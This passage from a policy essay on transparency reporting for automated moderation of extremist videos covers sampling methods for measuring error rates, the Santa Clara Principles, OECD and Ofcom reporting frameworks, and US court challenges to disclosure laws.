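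Record-keeping may be the bigger burden. Google told the eSafety Commissioner that, because of its data retention policies, it couldn't say whether automated tools or user reports had led to the removals behind its 18 Google Drive appeals. A platform can't recover these details later, so it has to start recording them before the quarter begins. But the OECD's *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online 2022* (2022) concluded that neither small size nor encryption is an insurmountable barrier to reporting. Its greater concern was that jurisdictions were imposing different requirements, which is a reason for them to share one short list.

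### Checking without knowing the first verdict

The tendency to defer to an earlier verdict can also make a re-check less accurate. Suppose the re-checkers can see the original verdicts and defer to them in four out of ten mistaken removals. They then find 219 mistakes instead of 365, and the platform reports an error rate of 3% instead of 5%.

The re-checkers' pile should include flagged videos that stayed up. If the re-checkers know that the platform removed every video in the pile, they know the verdicts even when the screen hides them. The specimen has 28,000 flagged videos that stayed up, counting the flags that reviewers rejected before any action and those that software closed. Mixing in 2,000 of them would disguise the verdicts a little and also test the decisions to leave videos up. If 80 of the 2,000 should have come down, the platform wrongly left up about 1,120 of the 28,000.

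The re-checkers will also make mistakes, which can substantially distort the measured error rate when the true rate is low. If they misjudge 2% of the 7,300 removals, they will call about 139 correct removals wrong and overlook about 7 real mistakes. The measured error rate would then be 6.8% instead of the true 5%, well outside the stated margin. Having two people judge each video separately, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce this problem but double the number of reviewers needed to about eight.

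### Rare languages and missed videos

A random sample contains few videos in languages that few uploaders use. If Somali accounts for 0.5% of the specimen's removals, there are 360 Somali removals in the quarter, and about 37 of them will be in the sample. If four of those 37 are wrong, the error rate for Somali could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 25%. That range is too wide for a language used both by extremist groups and by journalists who report on them.

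A separate sample for each such language would fix this. Here, the platform could re-check all 360 videos in about 60 hours. It should still give Somali a weight of 0.5% when it calculates the overall error rate.

Re-checking flagged videos also can't reveal propaganda that the software never flagged. Finding it requires a sample of unflagged videos, but a simple random sample works badly because so few of them break the rules. If one unflagged video in 10,000 is extremist, a random sample of 7,300 will probably include one or none.

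A platform can get a better estimate by checking a larger share of the videos where misses are likely. Suppose the imaginary platform has 20 million unflagged videos, of which 200,000 scored just below the classifier's cut-off. Reviewers check 2,000 of those and find 40 that break the rules, which implies about 4,000 in that group. They also check 20,000 of the other 19.8 million and find none. By a standard rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate in this larger group is 3 ÷ 20,000, so it could still contain about 3,000 missed videos. The platform could then estimate that it removes between 89% and 93% of the extremist videos on its service, before allowing for the margins of error in the other samples.

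YouTube's Violative View Rate is also based on a sample, but of views rather than videos, so widely watched videos count for more. Google cited the rate when the eSafety Commissioner asked how it tests whether YouTube's recommendations amplify extremist material, although it covers every policy except spam. A separate rate for extremism would need a much larger sample. If about 0.1% of views are of videos that break some rule, and a twentieth of those views are of extremist videos, reviewers would find about one such view in every 20,000.

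Figures on missed videos are also the ones that could help extremists most. If a table showed that software misses half the propaganda in one language, recruiters would have a good idea which language to post in. Publishing the rate of wrongful removals is much less risky, because a propagandist gains little from knowing that 7% of automated removals were mistakes. A platform could therefore publish one overall figure for missed videos and give the breakdown by language only to auditors and to regulator-approved researchers who agree to keep it confidential. It could publish counts by detection method six months late, when some of the tactics behind them will have changed.

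Australia's eSafety Commissioner has already had to decide what to publish and what to withhold. After consulting law enforcement agencies and other experts, it withheld the specific signals that companies use to recognise banned users who come back. It published only whether each service used a "minimal", "several" or "multiple" number of them. But it also published that YouTube's hashes catch only exact copies, a fact that would be more useful to someone trying to evade detection than anything in the specimen table.

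### What existing frameworks ask for

Human rights groups and academics have asked for figures like these since 2018, when they drew up the Santa Clara Principles on transparency in content moderation. Fourteen organisations, including WITNESS and two branches of the ACLU, wrote the second edition after a consultation in 2020 and 2021. The table compares the proposed figures with that edition, with Australia's questions to Google and with the EU's template.

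| Proposed figure | Santa Clara Principles | eSafety Commissioner's questions to Google | EU template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine flags by method | Partly: flags by source, with automation as one source | No count, only which tools Google used | No |
| Automated removals | A description of when software acts alone, no count | Only indirectly, through the share sent to review | Yes, for terrorist content |
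| Reviews before and after action | The "extent" of human oversight | Share sent to review, without the timing | No |
| Reviewer rejections | No | No | No |
| Appeals and reversals | Yes, by policy, including for machine-flagged content | Yes, by automated tool or user report | Only for all policies together |
| Random re-checks | Accuracy by language and category, no set method | No | Accuracy for all policies together, no set method |
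| Sample of unflagged videos | No | No | Recall, for all policies together |

None of the three covers the number of machine flags that reviewers rejected, which Hutt wanted from YouTube in 2018. The Santa Clara Principles come closest. They suggest that companies report how many items automation flagged under each policy. If a company also reported how many of those items it acted on, readers could subtract to estimate how many flags reviewers rejected.

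The Principles cover some things that other frameworks miss. They ask for the number of posts a company restores without an appeal, which corresponds to the 400 in the specimen. They also ask for separate figures on removals during crises such as the pandemic, which would make YouTube's record for 2020 much easier to interpret.

Endorsing the Santa Clara Principles has committed companies to little. Twelve companies, including Google, have endorsed them, but a later report by the Principles' coalition found that only Reddit had fully implemented the simpler first edition, and that YouTube, Facebook and Twitter "were significantly lacking".

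The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a voluntary reporting framework that covers only terrorist and violent extremist content. The OECD launched it in May 2022 as a website where companies can file standardised reports and anyone can read them. Companies answer a questionnaire on 12 main topics, which the OECD designed to produce "a baseline level of transparency" from services of every size. Because the questionnaire is a common form for this one subject, it would be a convenient place for the six figures, but any company can decline to fill it in.

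Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, may be able to demand all of these disclosures. The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) lets it ask large services about their systems and processes for dealing with illegal content, which includes terrorist content. The schedule containing this power, *Transparency reports by providers of Category 1 services* (2024), also covers how much illegal content there is on a service and how it spreads. Counts of flags, reviews and rejections seem to fit the first power, and a sample of unflagged videos the second. Ofcom sends each company a notice that sets the contents, format and dates of its report, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Transparency reporting*.

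On 10 July 2026, Ofcom published its register of the services that must report, according to Littlewood and Miah's *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services* (2026). Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* lists YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, WhatsApp and Reddit among those in the top category. Under the timetable in Ofcom's *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025), these companies will publish their first reports by summer 2027, and Ofcom will begin publishing its own conclusions in 2028.

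In April 2026, Ofcom had not yet decided what transparency reports must contain. Ofcom's *Transparency* (2026) gave civil society groups and the public two weeks to say what information they wanted, and said that companies would receive draft notices after the register was published. Ofcom has the power to ask for data on reviewer rejections, but the Act does not require it to.

Ofcom may request the six figures one year and not the next, because its reports combine "core" information with "thematic" information that can change each year. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, warned during the consultation that such changes would make reports harder to compare. Ofcom could avoid this by making the six figures core information and keeping their definitions fixed. Changes in one company's rejection rate over several years would be more informative than a single year's results from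 ten companies.

### Comparing one platform with another

The OECD's first survey of the field, *Current approaches to terrorist and violent extremist content*, could not give a clear view of the whole industry in 2020, partly because definitions of extremist content differed.

Such differences are a serious problem when comparing the number of removals. They matter less for the rejection rate and the audited error rate, because both measure how well a platform applies its own rules. But even if a platform that bans only groups on the United Nations list and one that bans every violent militia both had an error rate of 5%, the comparison wouldn't be quite fair, because the broader rule probably produces more difficult cases. To see how much the definitions differ in practice, a regulator could ask reviewers at every company to judge the same 200 clips.

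Comparing platforms by their overall rejection rate can mislead even when they have identical rules and equally good software. In the specimen, reviewers rejected 33% of the flags they saw before any action was taken. Suppose another platform sends its reviewers 40,000 exact matches and 14,000 classifier flags, and they reject the same share of each type. Their overall rejection rate is only 13%. The second platform looks far more accurate, but only because a larger share of what its reviewers see is exact matches. This is the main reason for publishing figures by detection method.

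Companies worry about this too. The CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology firms, asked Ofcom to consult a company before publishing results about it, so that the company could explain changes over time. That seems reasonable if the company can add context but can't veto the figures. The eSafety Commissioner worked this way, showing each company a draft of the summary about it and considering the company's comments before publication. In its final guidance, Ofcom added safeguards against misread comparisons, according to MLex's *Online platforms receive final guidance on UK transparency reports* (2025).

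All of these efforts concentrate on the biggest platforms. Beauvais explains in *Transparency Reporting on Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content Online, 4th Edition* that the OECD's later surveys also cover the 50 services that terrorist and violent extremist groups exploit or rely on most. Some of these services are unlikely to fill in a voluntary form, and complete figures from YouTube would not cover material that had moved to them.

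### Can an American state require it?

In the United States, companies can argue that a law requiring them to publish such figures violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. X made this argument against California's disclosure law, and a settlement blocked part of that law.

X has done worse in New York, where it challenged the Stop Hiding Hate Act, a state law that requires social media companies to report on their content moderation policies. X said the Act exposed it to lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech". John Cronan, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed the case in August 2026 (Stempel, 2026). He held that the law requires "purely factual and uncontroversial information" and is reasonably related to the state's interest in helping people make informed choices about social media. He compared this information to calorie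 counts, which are still facts even though Burger King chooses to sell higher-calorie food than the salad chain Sweetgreen.

The dismissal is with prejudice, so X can't bring the same claims again, although it can appeal. That June, the state's highest court concluded that another New York law, on hateful conduct, probably doesn't violate the First Amendment, because companies don't have to adopt the state's definition of the term, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026). The ruling will influence a separate federal appeal by the legal blogger Eugene Volokh and the video site Rumble.

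The proposed figures should be easier to defend than many disclosures. Each is a count of what a company did under its own rules, so a state could require the numbers without defining extremism. Definitions would still differ between companies, but a law that imposed a common one would be more open to X's objection. A company could also argue that "extremist" is a controversial label even when it chose the label itself, and a New York trial judge's ruling doesn't bind courts in other states.

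YouTube could publish the number of flags its reviewers reject without waiting for the courts. It reported its 2023 figures to California voluntarily.
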